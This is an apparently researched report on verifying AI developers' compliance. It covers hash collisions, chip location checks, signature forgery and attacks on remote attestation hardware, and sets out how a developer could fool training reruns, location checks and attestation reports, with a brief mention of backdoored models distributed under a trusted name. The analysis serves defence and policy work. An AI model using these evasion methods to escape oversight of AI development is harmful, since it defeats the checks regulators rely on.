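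Suppose the developer used forbidden data in some segments of the training run and has prepared harmless data with the same hashes. The inspector picks one of these segments, loads its starting checkpoint and repeats the training on the harmless data. The result does not match the checkpoint at the end of the segment, because different data produced that checkpoint, so the rerun exposes the substitution even though every hash matches. If the developer has substituted data in 5 per cent of the segments, an inspector who repeats 60 segments at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one substitution.

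A more careful cheater would put the collision at a boundary between segments. Suppose segment 40 honestly ends at checkpoint A, and the developer has secretly trained a different model, B. The developer gives A and B the same hash, then starts segment 41 from B. The rerun of segment 40 arrives at A, and the rerun of segment 41 starts from B and proceeds correctly. Each segment passes when checked separately, although the recorded history jumps from one model to another. The developer can hide the colliding blocks because inspectors accept weights that only approximately match the recorded ones.

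The inspector can catch this by training through the boundary without stopping, or by loading the checkpoint once and using that copy for both segments. Sampling works less well here than against false data, because there may be only one bad boundary. In a run of 200 segments, an inspector who tests 60 boundaries at random has about a 30 per cent chance of testing the bad one.

Neither method can hide the electricity and chip time used for B. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the total declared work with readings from data-centre sensors such as power meters. The developer would have to explain the extra chip time with other false log entries, and the verifier could ask to rerun those jobs too. The comparison requires knowing how efficiently an honest job would have used the same chips. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, along with detecting code and data designed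 to fool partial reruns.

### How MD5 and SHA-1 broke

Both MD5 and SHA-1 took just over a decade to go from the first published weakness to a practical collision.

| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First published weakness | 1993, in its inner mixing function | 2005, in the full function |
| First practical collision | 2004 | 2017 |
| Later cost of an ordinary collision | About 2^16 steps, under a second on a PC | About 2^61 steps, or $11,000 |
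| Later cost of a chosen-prefix collision | About 2^39 steps, around a day on a PC | About 2^63 steps, or $45,000 |

Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found the first weakness in MD5, and in 1996 Hans Dobbertin found collisions that worked only if he could choose the function's starting state, which is fixed in real use. In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced genuine collisions in about an hour on a large IBM server. Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger followed with chosen-prefix collisions in 2007. The costs in the table come from further improvements that Stevens and colleagues published in 2009.

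In 2005, Wang and two colleagues described an attack on SHA-1 that needed about 2^69 steps, compared with 2^80 for trial and error. The first collision, the pair of PDF files from 2017, took roughly 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics-chip time. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a chosen-prefix collision in two months with 900 consumer graphics cards. They paid $75,000 but estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000.

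People often keep using a hash function after it breaks. Git, the system that most programmers use to track versions of their code, still relies on SHA-1. According to *Solving for faster SHA-1 collision detection* (Reis, 2026), software can reduce the danger by checking files for signs of a manufactured collision. On Reis's computer, an existing program with this check ran at 29 per cent of the speed of plain SHA-1, and Reis's own version runs at 68 to 81 per cent. A verifier with old SHA-1 records could run the same check on any file it loads during an inspection. But the check looks for traces of known attacks, so a file that a developer made with a new method might pass.

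Because collisions are expensive, a developer would also try to confine the difference between models A and B to a few pieces of the weights. If the models differ throughout and a Merkle tree covers the weights, the developer needs a separate collision for every piece that differs. The known shortcuts don't work on the upper levels of the tree, because they require freely chosen blocks and those levels contain only hashes. At $45,000 per collision, ten pieces would cost $450,000 and all two million would cost $90 billion.

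With Shavit's random snapshots of chip memory, the developer would need to prepare a new collision for every training step, because the weights change at each step and the developer does not know which one the chip will hash. At the same price per collision, faking a run of 100,000 steps would cost $4.5 billion, and the developer would have to find every collision without slowing the training.

### How close are the attacks on SHA-256?

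SHA-256 mixes each block into its internal state in 64 steps, and all published attacks are on versions with fewer steps. *Practical Collision on SHA-512* (Li, 2025) lists practical collisions for 27 steps in 2011, 28 in 2013 and 31 in 2024. Memory was the main obstacle to the 31-step collision. According to *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the best earlier attack needed about 2^49.8 steps of computation but also 2^48 units of memory.

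Progress was faster in 2026. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented the first 37-step attack, using an automated search for an important part that researchers had previously built by hand. A few months later, *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made collisions practical for 35 steps. In June, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the theoretical attacks to 38 steps.

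| Year | Most steps with a practical collision attack | Most steps with any collision attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 28 | 31 |
| 2024 | 31 | 31 |
| 2026 | 35 | 38 |

The June paper estimates that finding a collision for 36 steps takes 2^58.1 operations, few enough for someone to do it in practice. For 38 steps, it would take 2^104.3 operations. Even if each operation were a single arithmetic step, ten million H100 chips would need about 80 years. The method gives no useful attack on 39 or more of SHA-256's 64 steps.

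*New Records in Collision Attacks on SHA-2* (Li, Liu and Wang, 2024) reached 39 steps in practice, but only with a starting state chosen by the attacker. This does not produce two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Dobbertin obtained the same type of result for MD5 eight years before the first real MD5 collision, although his covered all of MD5's inner function.

Preimage attacks are further behind. The best theoretical one covers 47 steps and takes 2^255.6 operations, only about a quarter fewer than trial and error. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (Wain, 2026) presents preimages for 20 steps, which took about 2^46.6 operations, or 191 hours on a ten-core computer. Anyone can check this result, because Wain published the inputs. A developer that wanted to replace an honestly committed file would need to extend such an attack from 20 steps to 64.

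These results do not suggest that full SHA-256 is about to fail, but they do not guarantee a long warning either. SHA-1 users had 12 years between the first attack on the full function and the first collision, but the first published attack on full MD5 included working collisions. The evidence also applies only to SHA-256 and its close relatives, and many compliance proofs use newer hash functions that require less computation inside a proof.

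### Would a random salt from the verifier help?

In one proposed remedy, the verifier chooses a random string r, called a salt, and sends it to the developer. The developer must reply with the hash H(r, m), where m is the model file or transcript. The developer could not have predicted r, so any collision it prepared earlier should be useless.

This works only if the salt comes first. With H(m, r), two files that already collide put the hash function in the same internal state before it reaches r, so the same salt gives both files the same final hash. A Merkle tree has a similar weakness if the verifier adds the salt only at the root, because two colliding pieces already have the same hash by then. The developer has to put the salt at the start of every piece.

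Once the developer has seen the salt r, it can begin a new search for two files that collide when r is prepended to each. The salt therefore helps only if the developer must answer before that search can finish. After answering with an honest file, the developer would need a second preimage to replace that file.

SHA-1 illustrates how short a deadline would need to be. Reis measured plain SHA-1 at about three gigabytes a second, so hashing two terabytes would take around 11 minutes, and a Merkle tree lets many processors share the work. Leurent and Peyrin's chosen-prefix attack on SHA-1 used about 1.3 million hours of graphics-card time. If the work divided evenly, 100,000 chips no faster than the consumer cards they used would finish in 13 hours, and modern AI chips would be quicker. A one-week deadline would therefore be useless against a large developer, but a 20-minute deadline might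 work. No deadline is short enough for MD5, because finding an ordinary collision takes less than a second.

The verifier also has to guess how fast the developer's best attack is. Published attacks on MD5 went from taking an hour on a large server to under a second on a PC within five years. A deadline that looked too short for an attack in 2004 would soon have been long enough for one, and a developer with an unpublished improvement could have beaten it even earlier.

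Website certificates show how to avoid the deadline. In 2008, Stevens and colleagues used an MD5 collision and about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to obtain a certificate that would have let them impersonate almost any secure website. To prepare the collision, they had to predict the serial number near the start of the certificate, which they could do because the issuing company numbered its certificates in sequence. Industry rules now require unpredictable serial numbers. The issuer both chooses the number and signs the certificate, so an applicant has no time to search for a collision after learning the number.

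For AI verification, the equivalent would be a trusted cluster or chip firmware that receives the file first, then chooses the salt and computes the hash itself. The developer would learn the salt only when it was too late to change the file. Security would then no longer depend on the developer having too little time to find a collision after learning the salt, but the verifier would have to trust that the developer cannot predict or control the device's random numbers. This also doesn't protect hashes the developer committed to earlier without a salt. If two files already share an old hash, rehashing with a salt forces the developer to choose one of them, but the verifier cannot tell whether it chose the true one.

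## What happens to chip tracking and model provenance if signatures can be forged?

If someone could forge a chip's signature, a location check would still show that a device had answered from nearby, but that device might not be the chip. For models and media, a forger could sign any file in anyone's name, and people could disown files they had signed. A sound hash function would not prevent this, because the forger could hash a false file correctly and then sign the hash.

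### How a signed location check works

Suppose a US export licence lets a cloud company run advanced chips in Malaysia, and officials want to know whether the chips have gone to China. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank), the most promising way to find out is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version that uses trusted "landmark servers" at known positions. A check has four steps:

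1. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key.
3. The chip returns the signature with its certificate, a statement signed by the manufacturer that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip with a given serial number.
4. The server stops the clock and checks both signatures.

The message travels the distance twice, so the chip is at most d = c·t/2 away, where t is the measured time and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If t is 10 milliseconds, d is 1,500 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and the mainland is farther, so a chip in a Chinese data centre could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly.

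The random number must be unpredictable. Otherwise, the owner could have the chip sign the expected numbers in advance and leave the signatures on a computer in Malaysia.

An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Even without deliberate delay, answers take longer than the light-speed minimum, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the straightest route. If the chip spends two milliseconds signing its answer, that adds 300 kilometres to the upper bound on its distance.

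Practical systems therefore estimate distance from typical network delays. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports legislation on chip tracking, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (100 kilometres). Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best case at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres from each other. These estimates are easier to manipulate than the speed-of-light bound, because an owner with an unusually direct connection can make a chip seem closer than it is. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research finding that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

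### What changes when a cheater can compute the private key

A chip sends its public key whenever it answers a check, so its owner has a copy. If a mathematical break lets the owner compute the private key from the public one, the owner can ship the chip to China and leave an ordinary server in Malaysia to answer in its place. The server receives the check's random number, signs it with the chip's private key and replies within 10 milliseconds. The signatures are valid and the measured time is accurate, so the check still places the chip in Malaysia.

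The speed-of-light limit still applies, so the reply time still shows that some device able to sign as the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark, but it no longer shows that this device is the chip. Adding landmarks would only locate the stand-in server more precisely. The cheater must keep a machine near every place where it claims to have chips, but this costs little, since one modern processor can make thousands of signatures a second and could sign for every chip in a data centre.

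Without the private key, the owner could have the server in Malaysia forward each random number to the real chip in China, but the extra distance would delay the answer and reveal the forwarding. Scher and Thiergart therefore treat protecting the private key as the main security issue for this kind of tracking. They were concerned with someone extracting the key from the chip, which takes separate work for each chip.

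Only some attacks on a signature scheme would defeat the timed check. An attack that recovers the private key would, because it needs to succeed only once and the forger can then produce each signature in a fraction of a millisecond. An attack that forges signatures one at a time, taking an hour for each, would miss the deadline. It would still work against a licence or a signed model, because the forger can prepare those in advance.

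### ROCA

In 2017, Matúš Nemec, Marek Sýs and colleagues showed that they could compute private keys from public ones for millions of security chips already in use. The flaw, which they called ROCA, affected RSA keys that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had generated with the company's software library.

To find an RSA key's two secret primes quickly on a small chip, Infineon's library gave each one the form

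p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is the product of the first several dozen prime numbers. M was the same for all keys of a given length, and only k and a varied. A 256-bit prime built in this way contained only about 99 bits of randomness. The researchers tried possible values for the part that depends on a, and for each one they used a lattice technique called Coppersmith's method to search for a matching k. The pattern also left a trace in the public key, so anyone could test in under a millisecond whether a key was vulnerable.

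| RSA key length | Computing time, worst case | Cost of rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2 processor-hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 processor-days | $40 to $80 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 processor-years | $20,000 to $40,000 |

The work divides easily, so 1,000 processors could recover a 2,048-bit key in less than two months.

ROCA was an implementation flaw, and RSA keys from other software remained safe. But for owners of the affected chips, the effect was the same as that of a mathematical break, because an attacker could compute the private key from the public key alone, without touching the device. The flawed library had been in use since at least 2012 and had passed formal security certification.

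The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017 and announced it publicly in October. Computer makers issued updates for the security chips in their laptops, and Yubico replaced affected login tokens for free. Estonia had about 760,000 vulnerable identity cards, which citizens used to sign contracts and vote online. The government closed its public directory of the cards' keys in September and suspended the cards' certificates in early November. Cardholders could then switch their cards to elliptic-curve keys, online or at a service point. The switch was possible because the cards' chips already supported a second algorithm, whereas an AI chip with a single algorithm and a permanently fused key might have to be replaced.

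An attack that cost about $20,000 per key would not destroy chip tracking all at once. Impersonating 10,000 chips with separate keys would cost about $200 million, and each key would cost nearly as much as a chip like the H100. A cheater would do better to spend the money on breaking a key that covers many chips.

### Which key would do the most damage?

Chip tracking relies on the chip's own key, the manufacturer's root key, and the keys that sign firmware or operating licences. The table compares what a cheater could do with each key.

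| Private key | What the cheater could do | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's key | Answer location checks as that chip | An inspector who looks for the chip |
| Manufacturer's root key | Create identities for any number of chips | A separate list of genuine public keys |
| Firmware key | Make genuine chips run altered control software | A measurement that differs from the approved one |
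| Licence key | Let restricted chips run without permission | Power readings or site inspections |

An attacker who obtains only one chip's key does the least harm. If the real chip and the device impersonating it both answer checks, the verifier may notice the same identity in two places and revoke it.

The manufacturer uses its root key, directly or through intermediate keys, to sign the certificates of all its chips. A cheater with this key could certify a chip that does not exist and imitate it with ordinary software. A customer who sent secret model weights to this "chip" would be giving them to the forger. The cheater could also issue a second certificate that ties a key of its own to the serial number of a chip it has moved abroad. The verifier can prevent this by recording every chip's public key at the factory and accepting no others. But this defense fails if the cheater can easily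 compute private keys from public ones, because it can then use the recorded keys.

A cheater with the firmware key could make a genuine chip report false snapshots of its memory or exceed its speed limit. The cheater would need access to the chips to install the altered firmware, and remote attestation might reveal the change. With the licence key, the cheater could sign its own permission to operate. The chip would check that permission without consulting the regulator, so the regulator would never see the forgery.

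For location tracking, a broken root key does the most damage unless the verifier has its own list of public keys. Where the rules limit what chips may do, the firmware and licence keys matter more because they control the chips themselves. If all the keys use one algorithm and it is easy to break, these differences between keys hardly matter, since a cheater can break every key. If the attack is difficult, manufacturers can make it harder by making the root and firmware keys longer or using a different algorithm for them.

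### Chip tracking in late 2026

By early December 2026, US law did not yet require location verification for exported AI chips, but Congress was close to passing a bill that would let the government demand it. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July version of the bill, lists acceptable mechanisms: periodic on-site audits, certifications by a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips, signals through a trusted landmark server, and other methods the Secretary of Commerce approves.

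The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. A congressional press release quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* described location verification as a requirement, but the committee's text allows other mechanisms. According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have one year after enactment to require some mechanism that can reliably detect diversion. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could hide evidence before a periodic audit and argues for random or short-notice inspections. A break in digital signatures would not affect an audit that counts chips by hand, so the department's choice of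 mechanism will determine how much the law relies on cryptography.

On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the bill had changed little in the negotiations. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, but had not yet voted on this one.

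The bill does not create a licensing system for chips already in use. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would propose licences that advanced chips must verify before they can connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The licence key would then have the importance described above.

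In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster said that NVIDIA, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet them. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States. The software lets customers verify their chips' identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. NVIDIA says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery and that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Voltgrid News notes that nobody outside the company has checked that figure and that the announcement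 gives no start date.

Fleet Intelligence may differ considerably from a landmark-server check. NVIDIA's product description presents it mainly as a monitoring service. A program on the customer's server collects data about the chips and sends it to NVIDIA. Once a day or on request, the service also checks a signed report of each chip's state. The description does not mention measuring response times, and it describes grouping machines by the location in which customers enrol them. However, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system does use communication delays to assess location.

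The signed reports are available only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For the older Hopper chips, which include the H100, the service collects data without signed reports, so an owner who controls the server might falsify a chip's data without breaking any cryptography. This is a limit of the product rather than the chip, since Transformer reports that others have demonstrated signed location checks on the H100.

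On newer chips, a forger would need a private key. The public keys are easy to obtain because NVIDIA publishes certificates used for attestation on an open web service so that customers can check signatures. This is normal practice and harmless as long as nobody can compute a private key from a public one.

### Signed models and content records

A developer can sign a model so that users know where it came from. Software hashes each of the model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with the developer's private key. A user who downloads the model checks the signature and then recomputes the hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in 2025.

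C2PA is the standard for signed media records, which are publicly known as Content Credentials. Each editing program that supports C2PA can add a signed manifest describing its changes, so the records also form a history of the file.

A company can already sign false claims with its own key, so the most valuable signatures to forge are those of independent bodies. For example, a developer could forge an evaluator's report that its model had passed a test for dangerous capabilities, and include the hash of a model the evaluator never saw. The developer would not need a hash collision or a second version of the model. An evaluator could make this forgery easy to detect by publishing a list of all its reports.

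Other forgeries would harm people outside the regulatory process. An attacker could distribute a model with a hidden backdoor under a trusted laboratory's name. A propagandist could attach a news agency's signature to a synthetic image, or discredit a real photograph by attaching a signed record that lists an image generator as its source. A company could also fabricate a signed conversation in which a competitor's model explains how to make a weapon.

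### When a true signature becomes deniable

A signature is evidence against the signer because nobody else could have made it. Suppose a developer signs a declaration in 2026 stating that none of its training runs exceeded a legal limit, and investigators discover in 2030 that this was false. If a break has made forgery easy by then, the developer can claim that someone else produced the declaration. A dispute between states is even harder to settle, because the accusing state could have forged the evidence.

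Green, the cryptographer who reviewed the HAWK attack, has argued that deniability can be useful. Email providers sign outgoing messages to reduce spam, but these signatures also let strangers confirm that stolen emails are authentic. In 2020 he urged Google to change its signing keys regularly and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then forge an old email, so a signature would no longer prove that a stolen one was real. A mathematical break would likewise make every signature created with the broken algorithm deniable, including those that regulators want to keep as evidence.

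An old signature can still be trusted after its signature scheme is broken if independent evidence shows that it existed before anyone could have forged it. The signer or recipient can get this evidence by hashing the file together with its signature and sending the hash to a timestamping service, which returns a dated receipt. The hash must cover the signature because otherwise a forger could later add a false signature to an old file.

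If the timestamping service only signs the date with the same broken algorithm, a forger can produce a backdated receipt along with the forged signature. A safer service links all its receipts in a chain of hashes and regularly publishes the latest value where many people will keep a copy. The company Surety has printed a hash in *The New York Times* every week since 1995. A forger would have to find a second preimage or alter old newspapers in libraries around the world to backdate a document. If the hash function begins to look weak, the owner can have the file and its old receipt timestamped again with a stronger function before the old one fails.

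Landmark servers can also preserve evidence from location checks by regularly timestamping their logs. Each server generates the random number and measures the delay itself, so its log shows when the chip's signature arrived. A later break in the signature scheme would not cast doubt on checks that had already been timestamped.

A secret attack weakens this evidence, as it does with old hashes. If someone could already forge signatures in 2025, a signature timestamped in 2026 could have been forged, even if the public learned of the break only in 2030.

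## Does remote attestation fail through mathematics or through hardware?

Published attacks on remote attestation have exploited design mistakes, faulty firmware and the traffic between a processor and its memory, in one case with about $50 of equipment. None has broken the signature algorithms behind attestation. A mathematical break would be harder, but it would require no access to the machine and would undo some of the fixes for physical attacks.

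### The chain behind an attestation report

Cloud companies use remote attestation to assure customers that the companies cannot read what customers run on rented servers. A customer's software usually runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. AMD's SEV-SNP isolates a virtual machine and encrypts its memory. Intel offers SGX for single programs and the newer TDX for whole virtual machines. In AI verification, the verifier instead wants to know what a developer's own servers are running.

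A report depends on four links:

1. Measured code: the processor hashes the software as it starts.
2. Device key: the chip signs the hash, its firmware version and the verifier's random number with its private key.
3. Manufacturer's certificate: the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key.
4. Verifier's policy: the verifier decides which software, firmware versions and machines to accept.

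| Link | Mathematical assumption | Other assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Measured code | Nobody can find two programs with the same hash | Nobody can overwrite the hash after the chip records it |
| Device key | Nobody can forge a signature or compute the private key | The private key never leaves the chip |
| Manufacturer's certificate | Nobody can forge the manufacturer's signature | The manufacturer guards its root key and certifies only genuine chips |
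| Verifier's policy | None | The approved software and firmware have no exploitable flaws |

AMD's device key relies on both mathematical and hardware assumptions. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that each chip contains a secret root seed, which its built-in boot code hashes repeatedly to produce a different value for each firmware version. In simplified form, the root seed is s₂₅₅, each lower value is s_(i−1) = H(s_i), and firmware version v receives only s_v, from which it derives its signing key.

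Firmware can therefore compute the values for older versions but not for newer ones. An attacker who takes over version 10 cannot sign as version 11 without inverting the hash function, so an update restores trust in the chip. This depends on the root seed staying secret, since anyone who has s₂₅₅ can compute every other value.

For AI chips, the verifier needs two attestation reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which an Intel processor attests to the virtual machine and the NVIDIA GPU attests to itself. The GPU releases the session keys only after the whole chain passes its checks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) treats the virtual machine as a critical component because it fully controls the GPU's configuration. The GPU's security therefore depends partly on the CPU's attestation.

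### An unsuitable algorithm in AMD's microcode check

Microcode is low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. AMD signs its microcode updates so that processors load only genuine ones. The signature covers a hash of the update, but AMD's processors computed this hash with CMAC, which is not a hash function.

CMAC is a message authentication code, which combines a message with a secret key to produce a short tag. Two parties who share the key can use the tag to detect changes made by an outsider, but anyone who has the key can easily construct a different message with the same tag. A hash function has no key, so nobody has this advantage.

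Google researchers discovered the flaw, which they named EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161). Every processor needed the CMAC key to check updates, so extracting it from one would expose all those that shared it. According to Google's account, quoted in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), the key in an old Zen 1 processor was an example from a NIST publication, and AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. With this key, the researchers created public keys that had the same hash as AMD's own, and microcode that passed verification under a signature AMD had made for a different update.

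The attack needs administrator control of the server but no physical access. A cloud company or an AI developer already has that control over its own machines. In its security bulletin, AMD says that malicious microcode could destroy the confidentiality and integrity of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP.

AMD had used CMAC, a sound algorithm, for a purpose it does not suit. Nobody had broken RSA or AES, the cipher on which CMAC is built. For owners of the processors, though, the effect was much like a second-preimage attack on a hash function, because one discovery applied to several generations. In April 2025, AMD added its Zen 5 processors to the list of affected processors.

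Google reported the flaw in September 2024, AMD gave its customers a fix that December, and the companies disclosed the flaw publicly in February 2025. The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. Customers can check a server's attestation report to confirm that it has the fix. They can rely on the report because a separate security processor signs it, using an algorithm the flaw did not affect. If the flaw had affected that algorithm, an attacker could have forged a report showing that the server had the fix.

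### Deterministic memory encryption

A server's processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules. On current Intel and AMD servers this encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext each time. An eavesdropper cannot decrypt the traffic directly but can see when a value recurs. The eavesdropper can sometimes work out a signing key by comparing the traffic with the ciphertexts of known values.

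AES remains secure, but the way the processor uses it is weak. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe deterministic encryption as a step back from Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers. Intel made the change to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. WireTap and TEE.fail read the encrypted traffic, while Battering RAM redirects memory addresses so that the processor reads or overwrites the wrong data.

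| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Server memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer generation |
| Systems attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Effect on Intel attestation | Forged SGX reports | Exposure of SGX attestation keys | Forged SGX and TDX reports |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of a company that relies on attestation, says that extracting a key took less than 45 minutes with WireTap and about 15 with TEE.fail. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain, and received a secret meant only for protected machines. The TEE.fail team's forged TDX report passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical.

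Such attacks used to seem expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, described an earlier memory attack, and Chuang and colleagues cite a figure of about $170,000 for its equipment. For their own attack, Chuang and colleagues bought outdated laboratory instruments second-hand and built the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

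TEE.fail extracted the Intel key from a fully updated server. With that key, the researchers could sign attestation reports for software running unprotected on another computer. They also extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 servers, but the paper describes forged attestation reports only for Intel.

The researchers also defeated a check of NVIDIA's GPU attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. They forged the Intel report and paired it with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. The verification software accepted the pair while the AI workload ran without protection. A developer could use the same approach to hide a GPU doing forbidden work by submitting a report from another GPU that was following the rules. A verifier could make this harder by recording every GPU's identity and checking whether the same GPU appears in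 reports for several servers.

Intel and AMD both regard physical attacks as outside the protection these products offer. Intel decided not to assign a vulnerability number to WireTap or Battering RAM, and it maintained its position on physical attacks in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans to provide mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

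The companies' position makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider's guards. It gives an AI verifier little reassurance, because the developer under inspection owns the building and employs the guards.

### Attacks and fixes in 2026

In response to Battering RAM, Intel had pointed to a stronger memory mode on its recent Xeon processors, which adds a cryptographic check against tampering. That mode does not stop an attack from September 2026. For *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a $159 interposer that drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data as if it were current.

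The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to install the board. The researchers started their own virtual machine on an Intel server and replaced its recorded measurement with that of legitimate software. The processor then put a genuine signature on the false measurement. DDRop therefore breaks the first link of the chain without stealing a key or forging a signature. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD is more limited and that a simple software patch is not feasible.

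Two other attacks on AMD processors need no physical access. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one of them, Fabricked, in April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The attacker must control the motherboard's firmware, as the server's operator does. Fabricked gives the operator full access to a protected virtual machine's memory and lets a malicious program pass attestation as a trusted one. The researchers report that it succeeds every time. AMD has listed firmware updates for three generations of its processors.

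In May, Shen and Qin showed that software alone could extract the root seed from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. Their attack requires control of the server and the ability to load old firmware. Anyone with the seed can sign valid reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released. The hash chain works as designed, but its starting value is no longer secret. New firmware cannot restore trust in a processor once its owner has copied the seed, so a cautious verifier would have to stop accepting reports from Milan processors.

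Attestation can also fail when every report is genuine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on protocols that combine attestation with an encrypted connection. A customer could check a legitimate server's report and then unknowingly send data to a malicious one, even if the attacker had not broken any algorithm or extracted a key from a chip. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this attack.

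### What if the signature algorithm itself broke?

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sign their attestation reports with ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature algorithm. If someone found a fast way to compute ECDSA private keys from public ones, they could compute a chip's private key and use it to sign a false report that the chip was running any software and firmware version they chose.

As with forged location responses, the attacker would not need to go near the chip. The method would work on all three companies' chips, including ones they had not yet made. AMD's versioned keys would not protect against this, because each version's key is also an ECDSA key.

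A break in the hash function would have narrower effects. A developer could submit harmless software for approval and then run a different program with the same measurement, but the developer would still need a genuine chip to sign the report.

If recovering each ECDSA key mathematically cost $20,000, about as much as recovering a 2,048-bit key from the flawed Infineon chips, a cheater with physical access to a server would save money by using TEE.fail instead, because its equipment is reusable.

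### Do mathematical breaks matter if hardware is easier to attack?

The history of these systems suggests that verifiers should worry about hardware first. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists new attacks on Intel's or AMD's protections every year from 2023 to 2025, and Fabricked, the Milan attack and DDRop followed in 2026. Over the same period, nobody published a practical break of ECDSA or RSA at commonly used key sizes. A cheater today can attack the hardware with equipment that costs under $1,000, while breaking the mathematics would require a discovery that may never come.

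A physical attack on one server can also undermine attestation for others. If a verifier accepts reports from any genuine Intel server, a developer who extracts one key can sign reports for an entire data centre. Under such a lax policy, the TEE.fail attack does almost as much damage as a mathematical break.

The physical attack takes more work under a stricter policy, where the verifier records the identity of every server and expects a separate report from each. A developer with 100,000 AI chips, eight to a server, would have to extract 12,500 keys. At 15 minutes each, this would take about 3,100 hours, or nine months for two full-time technicians. A large company could easily afford the work, but guards, cameras or a whistleblower might notice it. Someone who computed the keys mathematically could do so in another country, without anyone in the data centre needing to know.

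A later inspection may not reveal a physical attack, because the owner can remove the interposer after extracting the key and doesn't need to open the processor. Shavit's reliance on inspectors finding physical damage therefore looks less safe than it did in 2023. The verifier would need seals or cameras on the servers before an attack.

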